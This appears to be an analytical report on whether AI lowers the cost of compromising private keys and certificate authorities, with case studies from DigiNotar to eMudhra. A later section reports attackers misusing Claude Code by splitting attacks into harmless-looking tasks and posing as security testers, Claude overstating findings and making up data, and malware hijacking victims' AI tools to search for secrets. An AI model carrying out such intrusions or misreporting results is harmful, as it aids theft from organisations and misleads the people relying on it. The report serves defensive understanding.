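# Do AI tools make attacks on cryptographic keys and certificate authorities cheaper? The evidence

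## How keys and certificates create trust, and what breaking it costs

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact recognise each other and exchange encrypted data. Each key owner has a pair of numbers, a private key that they keep secret and a public key that anyone can see. Secure websites, signed software and most encrypted internet traffic depend on private keys staying secret and on certificate authorities (CAs), the organisations that vouch for the link between a public key and its owner. An attacker who obtains a private key, or gets a CA to vouch for the wrong party, can impersonate a bank or a software publisher. Such attacks predate current AI, but language models (AI systems trained on text, which now also write code and operate other programs) and other automated search may change how much the attacks cost, depending on what an attacker has to get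 past.

### How a browser checks a website

The owner of a private key signs data by computing a short number, the signature, from the data and the key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one letter of the data has changed. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature unless the method or the key is weak.

A signature shows that its maker holds a certain private key, but not who the maker is. Certificates fill that gap with a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named website, organisation or software publisher. Certificate Transparency, a project that maintains public records of certificates, describes how a website gets one. The site's owner generates a key pair and sends a certificate authority (CA) a request that contains the public key and proves possession of the private key, which never has to leave the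 owner. The owner then proves control of the domain name. The CA puts the name and the public key into a certificate, signs it with its own private key and sends it back.

Proving control of the name is called domain validation, and software does nearly all of it. CAs and browser makers write the rules together in the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, and CAs must follow them because browsers enforce them. Typically the CA gives the applicant an unpredictable value, then looks for it in a file on the website or in the domain's entry in the DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. An attacker who diverts internet traffic near the CA could fake the answer, so the CA must repeat the check from at least four other network locations (five from 15 December 2026), all at least 500 km apart. No more than one may return a different result. Domain owners can also publish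 a DNS record, called a CAA record, that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for their domain.

Browsers and operating systems come with a list of root certificates, which belong to the CAs they trust. Root keys are too valuable for daily use, so CAs keep them in vault-like facilities, and the rules require a person to give a direct command each time a root key signs. CAs use root keys to sign certificates for intermediate CAs, whose keys sign the certificates of websites. This sequence of signatures from the website up to the root is the trust chain. With few exceptions, any CA on the list can issue a certificate for any domain, so the security of even a well-run website depends partly on CAs it has never dealt with.

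When someone opens a secure address, roughly the following happens:

1. The server sends its certificate, along with the intermediate certificates above it.
2. The browser compares the name in the certificate with the address and checks the dates.
3. It checks each signature in the chain until it arrives at a root on its own list.
4. It looks for proof that the certificate went to public logs, and for any sign that the certificate is no longer good.
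5. The server signs data from this particular connection with its private key, and the browser checks the result against the public key in the certificate. The two sides agree on a temporary key for the traffic.

The certificate is public, but the last step makes a copy of it useless to an impostor who lacks the private key.

The public logs in step 4 are called Certificate Transparency (CT) logs. Before issuing a certificate, a CA sends a preliminary version to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the entry, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two such timestamps. The logs are append-only. Each one combines all its entries, through layers of hashes (short digital fingerprints), into a single value that the operator signs, so nobody can delete or alter an old entry unnoticed. Monitoring services read the logs and alert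 domain owners to certificates the owners did not request. Logging only helps people detect false certificates, so a false certificate in a log still works until somebody notices it and acts.

To revoke a certificate, a CA announces before the expiry date that it must no longer be trusted. The CA must do this within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that a website's key was stolen, or within seven days for an intermediate CA's certificate. *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues) describes two ways the announcement reaches browsers. Chrome receives a short, hand-picked list of the most dangerous cases, which Google can update several times a day. Firefox downloads a compressed record of revoked certificates that is meant to be comprehensive and is updated every 12 hours. If revocation fails, browsers can continue to trust the certificate until it expires, which for newly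 issued website certificates is currently after 200 days at most.

### Signed software and keys in hardware

Code signing applies the same system to programs. A publisher signs its software, and the user's computer checks who published it and whether anyone has altered it since. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) notes that the certificate identifies only the publisher and no particular program, so malicious software with a genuine signature passes the check. Since June 2023, publishers have had to keep their signing keys in certified hardware. Before that, according to Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022), many keys could be kept in ordinary software, where they were easy to copy. A hardware security module (HSM) uses a private key internally and is built not to reveal it. Cloud key management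 services offer the same protection for rent: the provider holds the key, and the customer's programs send it things to sign or decrypt. With either arrangement, an intruder who takes over a computer that has permission to request signatures cannot copy the key but can use it for as long as the access lasts. With a cloud service, an intruder would instead try to steal the password or access token that authorises the request. Security staff call all such credentials, including private keys, secrets.

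### Five routes to a compromise

The most direct route is to steal a stored key. A website's key is often a small file, and copies end up in public code repositories, backups, packaged software or on hacked servers. The key itself doesn't identify its website, but Ferry and colleagues note that its public half also appears in the certificate, so the CT logs can connect it to a site. To impersonate that site, the thief also needs a position on the network path between the visitor and the site, because otherwise the visitor's browser connects to the real server. From that position, the thief can read and change traffic. The thief may also be able to read recordings of old connections if the site used an older key exchange that did not create a new temporary key each time.

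Other stolen keys expose more people. A thief with a code-signing key can attack everyone whose computer trusts that publisher, and needs a way to get a program onto their machines rather than a position on the network path. A thief with a CA's key can sign certificates for any domain, which exposes everyone whose software trusts that CA. CT makes these forgeries harder to hide. Chrome and Safari require timestamps from CT logs, so the forger must either submit the false certificate to the logs, where monitors can find it, or target software that does not require timestamps.

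An attacker can also compute a private key from its public key, because the two are mathematically related. In RSA, the older of the two methods in general use for certificates, the public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret primes, N = p × q, and anyone who finds p and q can work out the private key. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number d and the public key is a point on a curve, Q = dG, which is the sum of d copies of a fixed point G. Computing Q from d is quick, but computing d from Q should be infeasible.

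Key strength, measured in bits, describes how hard a key is to break. A strength of n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. Strength can be lower than key length. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key has a strength of about 128 bits because the number of steps in the best general attack is roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. Each extra bit of strength doubles the work, so an attack that halves the strength from 128 bits to 64 divides the work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

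These figures assume that the owner chose the key at random and that nobody finds a better method of attack. The first assumption sometimes fails. The CA/Browser Forum requires CAs to reject several known types of weak website keys, including RSA keys whose two primes are so close together that Fermat's factoring method finds them within 100 rounds. CAs can also make such mistakes themselves. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the CA's private keys was the number four instead of a random 384-bit number. An attacker who computes a key can do everything they could with a stolen one, and the owner has no break-in to discover. If the second assumption fails because someone finds a better mathematical attack, it exposes everyone who uses the cryptographic method at the affected strength, whereas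 a weak key exposes only its owner and the people who rely on that owner.

Attackers can also exploit software flaws, and the effect depends on which software has the flaw. A flaw in a program that holds keys, such as a web server or a signing system, may let an outsider read the key from memory or issue commands to the machine. Every operator running the vulnerable version is at risk until they install the update. A flaw in a program that checks certificates, such as a browser, a phone app or a shared library, may cause it to accept a certificate it should reject. The attacker then needs no real key and no CA, and the logs may contain no trace of the attack. This exposes the program's users, possibly on every site they visit, though the attacker still has to intercept their connection to the site.

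Attackers can deceive a CA or its staff where people take part in the checks. To issue a certificate that names a company, a CA relies on documents, registers and contact with the company's representatives, and an impostor can forge the documents and pose as a representative. An attacker can also trick an employee into giving up a login, or break into the issuing system, as intruders did at the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011. The CA/Browser Forum requires CAs to train the staff who verify applicants against phishing, and to require more than a password for any account that can directly cause a certificate to be issued. An attacker who deceives a clerk may get one false certificate under one name, while one who controls the issuing system may be able to get certificates for any domain. As long as it lasts, that control gives the attacker much the same reach as a stolen CA key.

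The last route is to take over the domain instead of attacking the CA. Whoever controls a domain's DNS entries can pass domain validation, so an honest CA will issue them a certificate without breaking any rules. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) reports that attackers compromised the national domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, changed DNS records and obtained certificates for several Google domains and for domains of other organisations. Google saw no reason to think the CAs had done anything wrong. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* cites a count by the news site iTnews, in which most of the certificates in each incident were issued within about 90 minutes. Nobody has independently reproduced that count.

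Checking from several locations is little help against this, because every location reads the same altered record. An attacker who can change DNS records can also send visitors to their own server, so they don't need to gain a network position separately, as a key thief must. Only visitors to the affected domains are exposed, but if a national registry is taken over, that can mean every domain under the country's ending.

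### Cost and uplift

Each of these attacks has several stages, and an attacker has to pay for all of them. Let c₁, c₂, … cₙ be the costs of the stages and p the probability that an attempt succeeds. The cost of a compromise is then

C = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / p

Dividing by p accounts for failure, because an attacker who succeeds one time in ten pays for ten attempts on average. The stages cover everything up to and including the use of the key or certificate, so getting onto the network path counts if the attack requires it. The cost also includes computing time, and skilled labour at the price of hiring it.

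Uplift is the change in C that AI causes compared with the best other tools available, with the attacker's skill and the target held fixed. Skill is held fixed because a tool may save a novice months and an expert an afternoon, so comparing a novice with AI to an expert without it mostly measures the difference between the two people. Likewise, comparing a hard target before AI with an easy one after it mostly measures the difference between the targets. The comparison is with the best other tools because, if an ordinary scanning program already finds a leaked key with C near zero, a language model that can find the same key provides almost no uplift.

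In a hypothetical attack, the attacker spends $10,000 finding a way in, $40,000 reaching the machine that holds the key, and $50,000 using the key before the owner replaces it. One attempt in ten succeeds.

| | Cost of one attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $100,000 | 10% | $1,000,000 |
| AI cuts the first stage by 90% | $91,000 | 10% | $910,000 |
| AI doubles the chance of success | $100,000 | 20% | $500,000 |

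Making the first stage, finding a way in, ten times cheaper cuts the total cost of a compromise by only 9%, and making it free would cut it by only 10%. A claim that AI had cut the cost of finding a way in by 90% could therefore be true even if the cost of a compromise had barely changed. However, doubling the chance of success halves the cost per success, even if no stage gets cheaper.

The formula includes the cost of every stage in every attempt, but a real attacker who fails early stops spending. Suppose that all the failures in the example happen at the first stage. The average attempt then costs $10,000 plus a tenth of the remaining $90,000, or $19,000, which comes to $190,000 per success. The 90% cut in the first stage's cost reduces that to $100,000, a saving of nearly half. Cheaper early stages therefore help most when attackers can try many targets and abandon those where an early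 stage fails, and much less when attackers usually fail late, after paying for most of the work.

### What can count as evidence

People cite capability demonstrations, incidents and attackers' use of language models as proof that AI has made such attacks cheaper. A capability demonstration shows that a system performed a task at least once under stated conditions. It doesn't establish the cost unless the experimenters also report the failed runs, the human help and the price of doing the same work another way. An incident shows that an attack on a real target succeeded, but investigators usually don't see the attacks that failed, so p remains unknown. Finding that an attacker used a language model doesn't show whether the same attacker would have failed, or paid more, without one.

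Measuring cost requires comparing people of similar skill doing the same task with and without AI, and counting every attempt, including failures. This is the only one of the three that can quantify uplift. The result applies only to the task tested, and a test that ends when the attacker obtains the key leaves out the work needed to use it.

Different kinds of public evidence bear on different parts of the formula. Case reports of compromised authorities and signing keys record which routes have worked against real targets, and reports of attackers who used AI also describe what the model did for them. Surveys of leaked keys bear on how cheap it already is to steal a stored key. Searches for flaws in cryptographic software bear on the cost of finding a way in, and mathematical attacks found with AI on the cost of computing a key. Laboratory studies of side channels (the power use, timing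 or radio signals that a device gives away while it computes) concern keys in hardware that an attacker can get close to. Warnings and industry claims without public evidence supply no figure for any term.

Controlled tests come closest to measuring how much AI helps attackers. Some give the task to AI agents alone, often on a cyber range, which is a simulated network for testing attackers and defenders. Others compare people with AI help to people without it. Operational records of detection, repair and replacement provide evidence about defence, especially how long a stolen key or false certificate stays useful.

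## Case reports of compromised authorities and signing keys

Attackers obtained false certificates and signing keys long before language models could help them. Two older cases, DigiNotar and Storm-0558, show roughly what such a compromise used to take. Three cases from 2026 happened when anyone could buy access to capable AI tools.

### DigiNotar and Storm-0558

In June 2011 an intruder broke into the public web servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and took a little over three weeks to reach the machines that issued certificates. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted at least 531 false certificates. One was valid for any address ending in google.com, and that August somebody used it to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar kept its private keys in HSMs, but the intruder could still get certificates signed by controlling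 the servers that sent signing requests to the HSMs. Fox-IT found that the public servers ran outdated software and that the issuing servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator password gave access to every issuing server. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September.

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a group in China that used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read victims' email in 2023. Microsoft used the key to sign login tokens for consumer accounts, not website certificates. A token is a short signed statement that its holder has already logged in. With the key, the group could write its own tokens, and a flaw in Microsoft's checks let them work on business and government mail systems too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people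 among the victims. Microsoft had made the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in 2021, but never did. It also never established how the group got the key. It first pointed to a crash report that might have contained a copy, then conceded that it had found no such report.

The intruder at DigiNotar had no language model to use, and no public investigation of Storm-0558, the group that stole a Microsoft signing key, has documented any use of AI. However, the Microsoft theft is a poor baseline for cost because nobody outside the group knows what it involved.

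### DigiCert: a file in a support chat

On 2 April 2026, someone posing as a customer opened a chat with the support staff of DigiCert, a large American CA, and sent a ZIP file that supposedly held a screenshot but contained a malicious program. DigiCert later filed an incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, where CAs account for their failures. According to Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*, which draws on that report, DigiCert's security tools blocked the program four times. Support agents are used to opening files from customers, so the agent kept trying, and the fifth attempt infected the workstation. The security blog Borecraft lists the filtering of file types first among the three contributing factors that DigiCert identified.

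The malware infected two machines. SecurityWeek reports that DigiCert found one on 3 April and the other only on 14 April, a delay it blamed on malfunctioning security software. The attackers moved from an infected machine to DigiCert's internal support portal, where staff can view a customer's account as the customer sees it. heise online's *After malware attack* explains that this view included the initialisation codes customers use to collect their certificates. Anyone with a code, a hardware token and the right software could collect the certificate.

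The attackers used the codes to collect extended validation (EV) code-signing certificates, for which a CA checks the publisher's identity most thoroughly. They did not have to forge company documents or pose as a company's representative, because the codes belonged to customers' accounts. They also did not have to steal a private key. Code-signing keys must be kept in certified hardware, which stops thieves from copying a publisher's key but does not stop an attacker who has their own token and can get DigiCert's system to accept it.

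VPN Central's *DigiCert breach exposed EV code signing certificates* dates unauthorised activity on the second machine to 4 April and the first outside report of a problem certificate to 5 April. DigiCert discovered the second infection nine days after that report. It revoked 60 code-signing certificates between 14 and 17 April, according to HackingPassion, a security blog. It had tied 27 of them directly to the attacker and revoked the other 33 as a precaution.

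DigiCert's *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026) describes a "limited number" of certificates and reports no evidence of broader impact on customers or systems. On 30 April, Microsoft responded by adding a detection for the stolen certificates to Defender, its antivirus program, but an error in the detection caused Defender to remove genuine DigiCert certificates from people's computers.

Criminals used the certificates to sign the Zhong Stealer malware. heise online thinks the group behind the malware probably carried out the attack too, since it specialises in targeting customer service staff, but HackingPassion considers the question open. DigiCert reported that Zhong Stealer had also been signed with stolen certificates from other CAs, so whoever distributes it evidently has more than one source of certificates.

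The attack required working malware, a hardware token, some knowledge of DigiCert's portal and a believable reason to send a file. A language model could have written the chat messages, and controlled trials of AI-written phishing give some idea of how much that helps. But the support agent expected files from strangers and retried a blocked one four times, so the attackers had little need for better-written messages. News coverage of DigiCert's report describes no use of AI.

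### The .gh, .sl and .as registries

The attackers who compromised the national domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa used their control of DNS records to get false certificates from honest CAs, without having to deceive the CAs' staff. CircleID linked 32 certificates to the hijacks, 12 of them for Google and YouTube domains.

Google learned of the hijacks in the week of 28 September 2026. It blocked the certificates for its own domains in Chrome and worked with the CAs to revoke them, so that other software would reject them too. By 6 October, when it published its account, it had also searched the CT logs for certificates issued to other victims and blocked those. Google advised domain owners to watch the logs for all their domains, including those they hardly use, and to publish restrictive CAA records. But CAA is weak protection against this attack, because the CA looks up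 the CAA record in the DNS, and an attacker who controls the DNS answers can change that record as well.

Nearly all the effort in this kind of attack goes into breaking into the registry. After that, the attacker can order certificates with the same free software that website owners use, and a CA's automated system issues them within minutes or seconds. An ordinary script can do this just as fast as AI, so the short time between the break-in and the certificates is not evidence that the attackers used AI. If AI made these attacks cheaper, it did so by helping with the break-in, and Google doesn't mention AI in that step.

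### eMudhra: eight keys that anyone could compute

eMudhra is an Indian CA with companies in the United States and the Netherlands. On 30 April 2025 it held a key ceremony, the formal procedure in which a CA creates its most important keys, and generated 16 keys for intermediate CAs. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) sets out what went wrong, based on the incident report that eMudhra posted on Mozilla's bug tracker in November 2026.

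The company generated the keys on one manufacturer's HSMs and planned to move them to another's at its American and European sites. HSMs from different manufacturers do not exchange keys easily, so the operations team wrote a Python script that encrypted each key for transport and decrypted it again. On the day of the ceremony, the team rehearsed the transfer after switching off the source HSM's certified security mode as an approved exception. The script then read each private key out of the HSM into the memory of an ordinary computer and rebuilt the key from that copy. For eight elliptic-curve keys, one line of the script kept only the first of the private key's 48 bytes.

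The rebuilt keys had almost the same labels as the originals, and the team sent the weak ones for certification. Nobody tested their strength or compared them with the keys the HSM had first generated. Six of the eight intermediate CAs could issue website certificates, and two could issue code-signing certificates. In May 2025 another CA, Sectigo, also signed certificates for all eight, which gave them a second trust chain to a widely trusted root.

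#### Why a one-byte key is no secret

The public key is Q = dG, and on P-384, the elliptic curve that eMudhra used, the private key d should be a random 384-bit number, which has up to 116 digits. If d is below 256, anyone can find it by counting:

1. Take Q from the public certificate and compare it with the fixed point G.
2. Add G to get 2G, and compare again.
3. Continue with 3G, 4G and so on until the result equals Q.

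The private key is the number of copies of G that add up to the public key. It lies between 1 and 255, so the search never takes more than 255 tries. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) describes recovering all eight keys on a laptop in less than a second. They were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237.

Counting is hopeless against a sound key, but there are shortcuts, and they explain why a 384-bit key has a strength of only about 192 bits. The easiest to follow is called baby-step giant-step. Let m be 2¹⁹², the square root of 2³⁸⁴. Every possible private key then equals im + j for some pair of numbers i and j below m. The attacker first makes a table of jG for every j, which takes about m steps. Next the attacker subtracts mG from Q again and again, at most m times, until the result appears in the table. At that point

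Q − i(mG) = jG, and therefore d = im + j.

The total is on the order of 2¹⁹² steps instead of 2³⁸⁴. No computer could store such a table, but other methods need about as many steps and very little memory. A billion computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would take roughly 2 × 10³² years to do 2¹⁹² steps.

#### Seventeen months in public view

The certificates looked normal because the public key, 4G, is a valid point on the curve, and signatures made with the private key, d = 4, pass every check. They got through automated format checks and two cycles of WebTrust, the standard audit for CAs.

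One sign of trouble appeared within a month. On 29 May 2025 eMudhra published lists of revoked certificates for the six website CAs with invalid signatures. According to a public record of the incident, Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), Sectigo noticed and emailed eMudhra on 3 June, but eMudhra's mail filter quarantined the message. A second email got through on 5 June, and eMudhra reissued the lists with valid signatures the next morning. It blamed an "incorrect CA key configuration" and introduced automated checks of future signatures.

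*How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?* (shenetworks, 2026) summarises a fuller explanation that eMudhra has since given. The company first signed the lists with the original, strong keys. Those signatures failed because the certificates contained the weak keys, so staff signed the lists again with the weak keys. The new automated checks could not have exposed the problem either, because a weak key produces valid signatures.

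People who look for weak keys also nearly found eMudhra's. In *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, Hanno (2026) writes that in November 2025 Theo Buehler suggested having badkeys, Hanno's tool for finding insecure public keys, check for elliptic-curve keys with small private values. That check would have found all eight keys if it had covered values up to 255. Hanno already had a script that generated such keys for values up to 16, so one of eMudhra's private keys was on his laptop. He also regularly scanned a public database of every intermediate CA certificate in use. If he had added the script's output to the tool's blocklist, his next scheduled scan would have found the key d = 4. Instead he looked for a more elegant method that would cover a wider range of values, and then got busy with other work.

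On 17 October 2026 a researcher who gave his name only as Wayne reported the keys to the browser makers. Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) records that, as proof, Wayne used all eight private keys to sign a one-line note, "We have a problem here", followed by his name. The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) gives the times of the first blocks.

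| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2026, 18:05 | Chrome's team receives the report |
| 17 October, 19:45 | Chrome blocks the six website CAs, 100 minutes later |
| 17 October, 20:06 | Mozilla receives the report |
| 17 October, 22:59 | Mozilla finishes blocking all eight CAs in Firefox |
| 18 October | eMudhra revokes all eight |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them; Mozilla and Google make the incident public |

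eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing, according to shenetworks. Greig reports that within days of the announcement, eMudhra said it was leaving the global website certificate business. In early November it revoked the other eight CAs from the same ceremony. The script had not shortened these CAs' RSA keys, but it had copied the private keys into the computer's memory, and eMudhra could not show that staff had handled them as its own rules required.

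#### Who could have used the keys

The CA keys cost nothing to obtain in this case, but to impersonate a website an attacker would still have needed a position on the network path and a victim whose software does not require CT. Chrome's team found no website certificates from these CAs in the logs, so no forged certificate could have worked by default in a browser that requires logging. Helme points out that most other software is less strict. Command-line download tools, programming languages and automatic updaters usually rely on a stored list of trusted CAs and check neither CT nor revocation. Such programs could have accepted forged certificates that left no public trace. Governments that can intercept traffic inside their own countries already have the necessary network position, and *Compromised TLS Certificates* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an early assessment that VPN users in such countries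 faced the most immediate threat.

Certificate Transparency logs cover website certificates, so the lack of entries there is not evidence about the two code-signing CAs. Anyone who found those CAs' keys could have made a code-signing certificate in any publisher's name. Nobody has reported finding such a certificate, but we can't rule out that one was made in the seventeen months before the report.

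#### Did the finder use AI?

It is unknown whether Wayne used an AI tool to find the keys. shenetworks quotes him as having found them while "playing with some new toys", guesses that he means a language model and asks him which one. Hanno thinks Wayne probably had help from AI tools in finding minor flaws in badkeys, which he reported the same day, but that is an inference about different work. Wayne told Hanno that he had not seen Buehler's proposal. Hanno says only that a different tool found the eMudhra keys. Google's paranoid_crypto, a tool released in 2022, already included checks for weak elliptic-curve keys.

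Even if Wayne did use a language model, it could not have saved any meaningful computation, because the test takes under a second with a few lines of ordinary code. The hard part was thinking to try it on a CA. Nobody reported doing so for seventeen months, although the certificates were public and the test was free. Hanno has found that any flaw in public-key cryptography that one can plausibly imagine usually turns up somewhere if one searches long enough. A model that tries hundreds of unlikely ideas might find mistakes that people leave untested, which would really help attackers as well as researchers.

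The eMudhra case is weak evidence for it, though. One person had proposed the right check eleven months earlier, and another had half of it running. Such keys may also be rare. Many people have searched for small elliptic-curve keys since October, and as far as Hanno knows, they have found no others in real use.

### What made these compromises cheap

| Case | What went wrong | What an attacker still had to do | Evidence of AI use |
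|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Outdated servers; one password for all the issuing machines | Intercept traffic | None; too early for language models |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Key overdue for retirement; faulty token check; theft unexplained | Send forged tokens to mail servers | None documented |
| DigiCert, 2026 | Agent opened a blocked file; portal displayed collection codes | Get people to run the signed malware | None documented |
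| .gh, .sl and .as, 2026 | Attackers gained control of national DNS records | Set up a server to receive the visitors | None documented |
| eMudhra, 2026 | Script cut keys to one byte; nobody tested them | Intercept traffic of software that ignores CT | Unknown for the finder; no known attacker |

None of these cases involved breaking sound cryptography. Human or process errors made attacks easy at DigiNotar, DigiCert and eMudhra. These errors did not need AI to occur, and people found or exploited similar ones before AI tools existed. For the same reason, the size of the damage is a poor guide to how much AI helps attackers. The eMudhra keys endangered more people than the DigiCert certificates did, yet AI could have saved an attacker the least computing in the eMudhra case.

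AI tools could help more where an attacker has to break in or deceive someone. Entering DigiNotar took weeks of skilled work, and an AI agent that did the same work in a day would have made the attack considerably cheaper. The saving at DigiCert would probably have been smaller, because the blocked attempts took the attackers almost no effort; the agent did the retrying for them. The possible saving for the registries and the Microsoft key is unknown, since it is not known how much work the first step took.

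These reports are much better evidence about errors than about attackers' tools. A CA writes an incident report to explain its own failure. eMudhra's 2025 report, for example, has headings for the timeline, root cause, lessons learned and planned repairs, but none for an attacker's methods. Logs and malware samples show which programs ran on a victim's machine, but seldom who or what wrote them, and a chat message written by a language model can look like one written by a person. The attackers at DigiCert or the registries may therefore have used AI at every stage without the investigators noticing.

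Even the details these reports cover can change. On 19 October eMudhra told Mozilla that the script had not affected its RSA keys, but three weeks later it had revoked the CAs that used them. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* that the company also hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. The company's account may therefore not be final. Direct evidence of AI use is more likely to come from the companies that run the models, which can look up what a suspected attacker asked for.

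## Case reports of attackers who used AI

Since 2025, Anthropic has published accounts of attackers who used its Claude language models. Security companies and government agencies have published others, based on evidence from victims' networks, malicious code and the attackers' own servers. Most of these attackers took passwords, access tokens or keys, but no account describes an attacker reaching a certificate authority's signing system.

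### Two users of Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it. The criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes programs and runs them on the user's computer, and may have attacked at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems and flagged the vulnerable ones. Inside a network, it found the important servers, extracted several sets of login details and advised the criminal on gaining more access. It also disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools and analysed victims' finances to set the ransom, usually between $75,000 and $500,000.

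The login details were a means of reaching records worth a ransom, and Anthropic mentions no CA, HSM or signing key. But the login details included credentials for Windows networks, and at DigiNotar a single Windows administrator password gave access to every issuing server. The value of such a password to an attacker depends mostly on which organization it belongs to.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a more automated campaign, which it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. The operators built a system around Claude Code that split each attack into small tasks that each looked harmless, and they told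 the model they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, performing several operations per second, faster than any person could. People picked the targets and decided when to move from scanning to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. Nearly all the tools were ordinary open-source security programs.

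Inside victims' networks, Claude collected login details and tested which other systems each one opened. These details included authentication certificates, which Claude found in configuration files. Such a certificate identifies a user or machine to a company's own systems, but it is useless without the matching private key. Anthropic does not say whether the files also contained the private keys, and it does not mention a CA, an HSM or a code-signing key in this case.

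Claude also made mistakes. It often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Some of the login details it reported did not work, and some of its important discoveries turned out to be public information. The operators therefore had to check its results, which offset part of whatever labour the AI saved. Anthropic considers the need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a great deal since September 2025, so the problem may be smaller now.

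### Nx and the Shai-Hulud worms

The attackers in the Nx case used AI tools that belonged to their victims. Nx is a free tool for building software, which programmers download from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. It has 4.6 million downloads a week (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). BeyondMachines, a security news site, traces the attack to a flaw that Nx's developers introduced into their automated build process on 21 August 2025. Attackers exploited the flaw to steal the token that authorises new releases on npm, and on 26 August they used it to publish malicious versions. These stayed online for just over five hours (Kurmi, 2025, *s1ngularity*) and may have reached thousands of developers.

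The malware ran as soon as a developer installed the package. If it found Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q among the developer's command-line tools, it used them to search the computer for files worth stealing. It then posted what it had collected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, under the victim's account, according to *CVE-2025-10894*, the official entry on the incident by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. The stolen data included cryptocurrency wallets, passwords and SSH keys, which are private keys for logging in to servers. The security company Wiz counted over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials and about 20,000 files, according to BeyondMachines. Two days after the attack, somebody began using the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private code public.

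The attackers did not need to steal a code-signing key, because the npm token let them release software in Nx's name to people who already trusted Nx. They obtained the token before they released the malware, which used the victims' AI tools.

Less than three weeks later, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, searching for the same kinds of secrets. It used TruffleHog, an ordinary open-source program that recognises passwords and keys by their format. Whenever it found an npm token, it used the token to add itself to the token owner's other packages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported more than 500 infected packages. A second version in November 2025 exposed stolen secrets in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories, according to Wiz.

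Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged with moderate confidence that a language model had helped write the script for the first Shai-Hulud worm, because of the comments and emoji in it. People write comments and emoji too, and the script's style doesn't show how long its author would have needed without a model.

The Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks both searched the computers of npm users for secrets. The Nx attack used language models, while Shai-Hulud used an ordinary scanner, which was enough for a very large theft. The comparison is rough, because Shai-Hulud owed its reach to spreading by itself rather than to better searching. A language model might also recognise secrets that have no fixed format, such as a password in somebody's notes. But Wiz's counts for Nx do not separate what the AI tools found from what the rest of the malware collected, so they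 are not evidence that the models added anything.

### Google's report of an AI-developed exploit

An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described an attacker's exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google believed AI had helped develop the exploit, and it had not reported such a case before. Criminals planned to use the exploit in a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for managing servers through a web browser. It got around the second step of a two-step login, so the criminals would still have needed a valid username and password for every server. Google told the tool's developers about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack. Google names no victims or stolen secrets.

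Google has "high confidence" that a language model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. It doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini, so it had to judge from the code. The script was neatly laid out with long explanations, like a textbook, and included an invented severity score for the flaw. The score is stronger evidence than the style, because a criminal would have little reason to add one, especially an invented one.

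These clues are weaker evidence about who found the flaw than about who wrote the script. Google relies on the type of flaw to judge who found it. The developer had written an exception into the program that contradicted the program's login rule. Common flaw-finding tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss logic errors. A language model can detect the contradiction in the code, but so can an experienced human reviewer, and Google doesn't estimate what hiring one would have cost the criminals.

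If the attack had gone ahead, it could have put website keys at risk, since whoever controls a server can usually read the key files stored on it. The exploit would have made one stage of stealing them cheaper, but the criminals would still have needed to get the passwords.

### ARTEX

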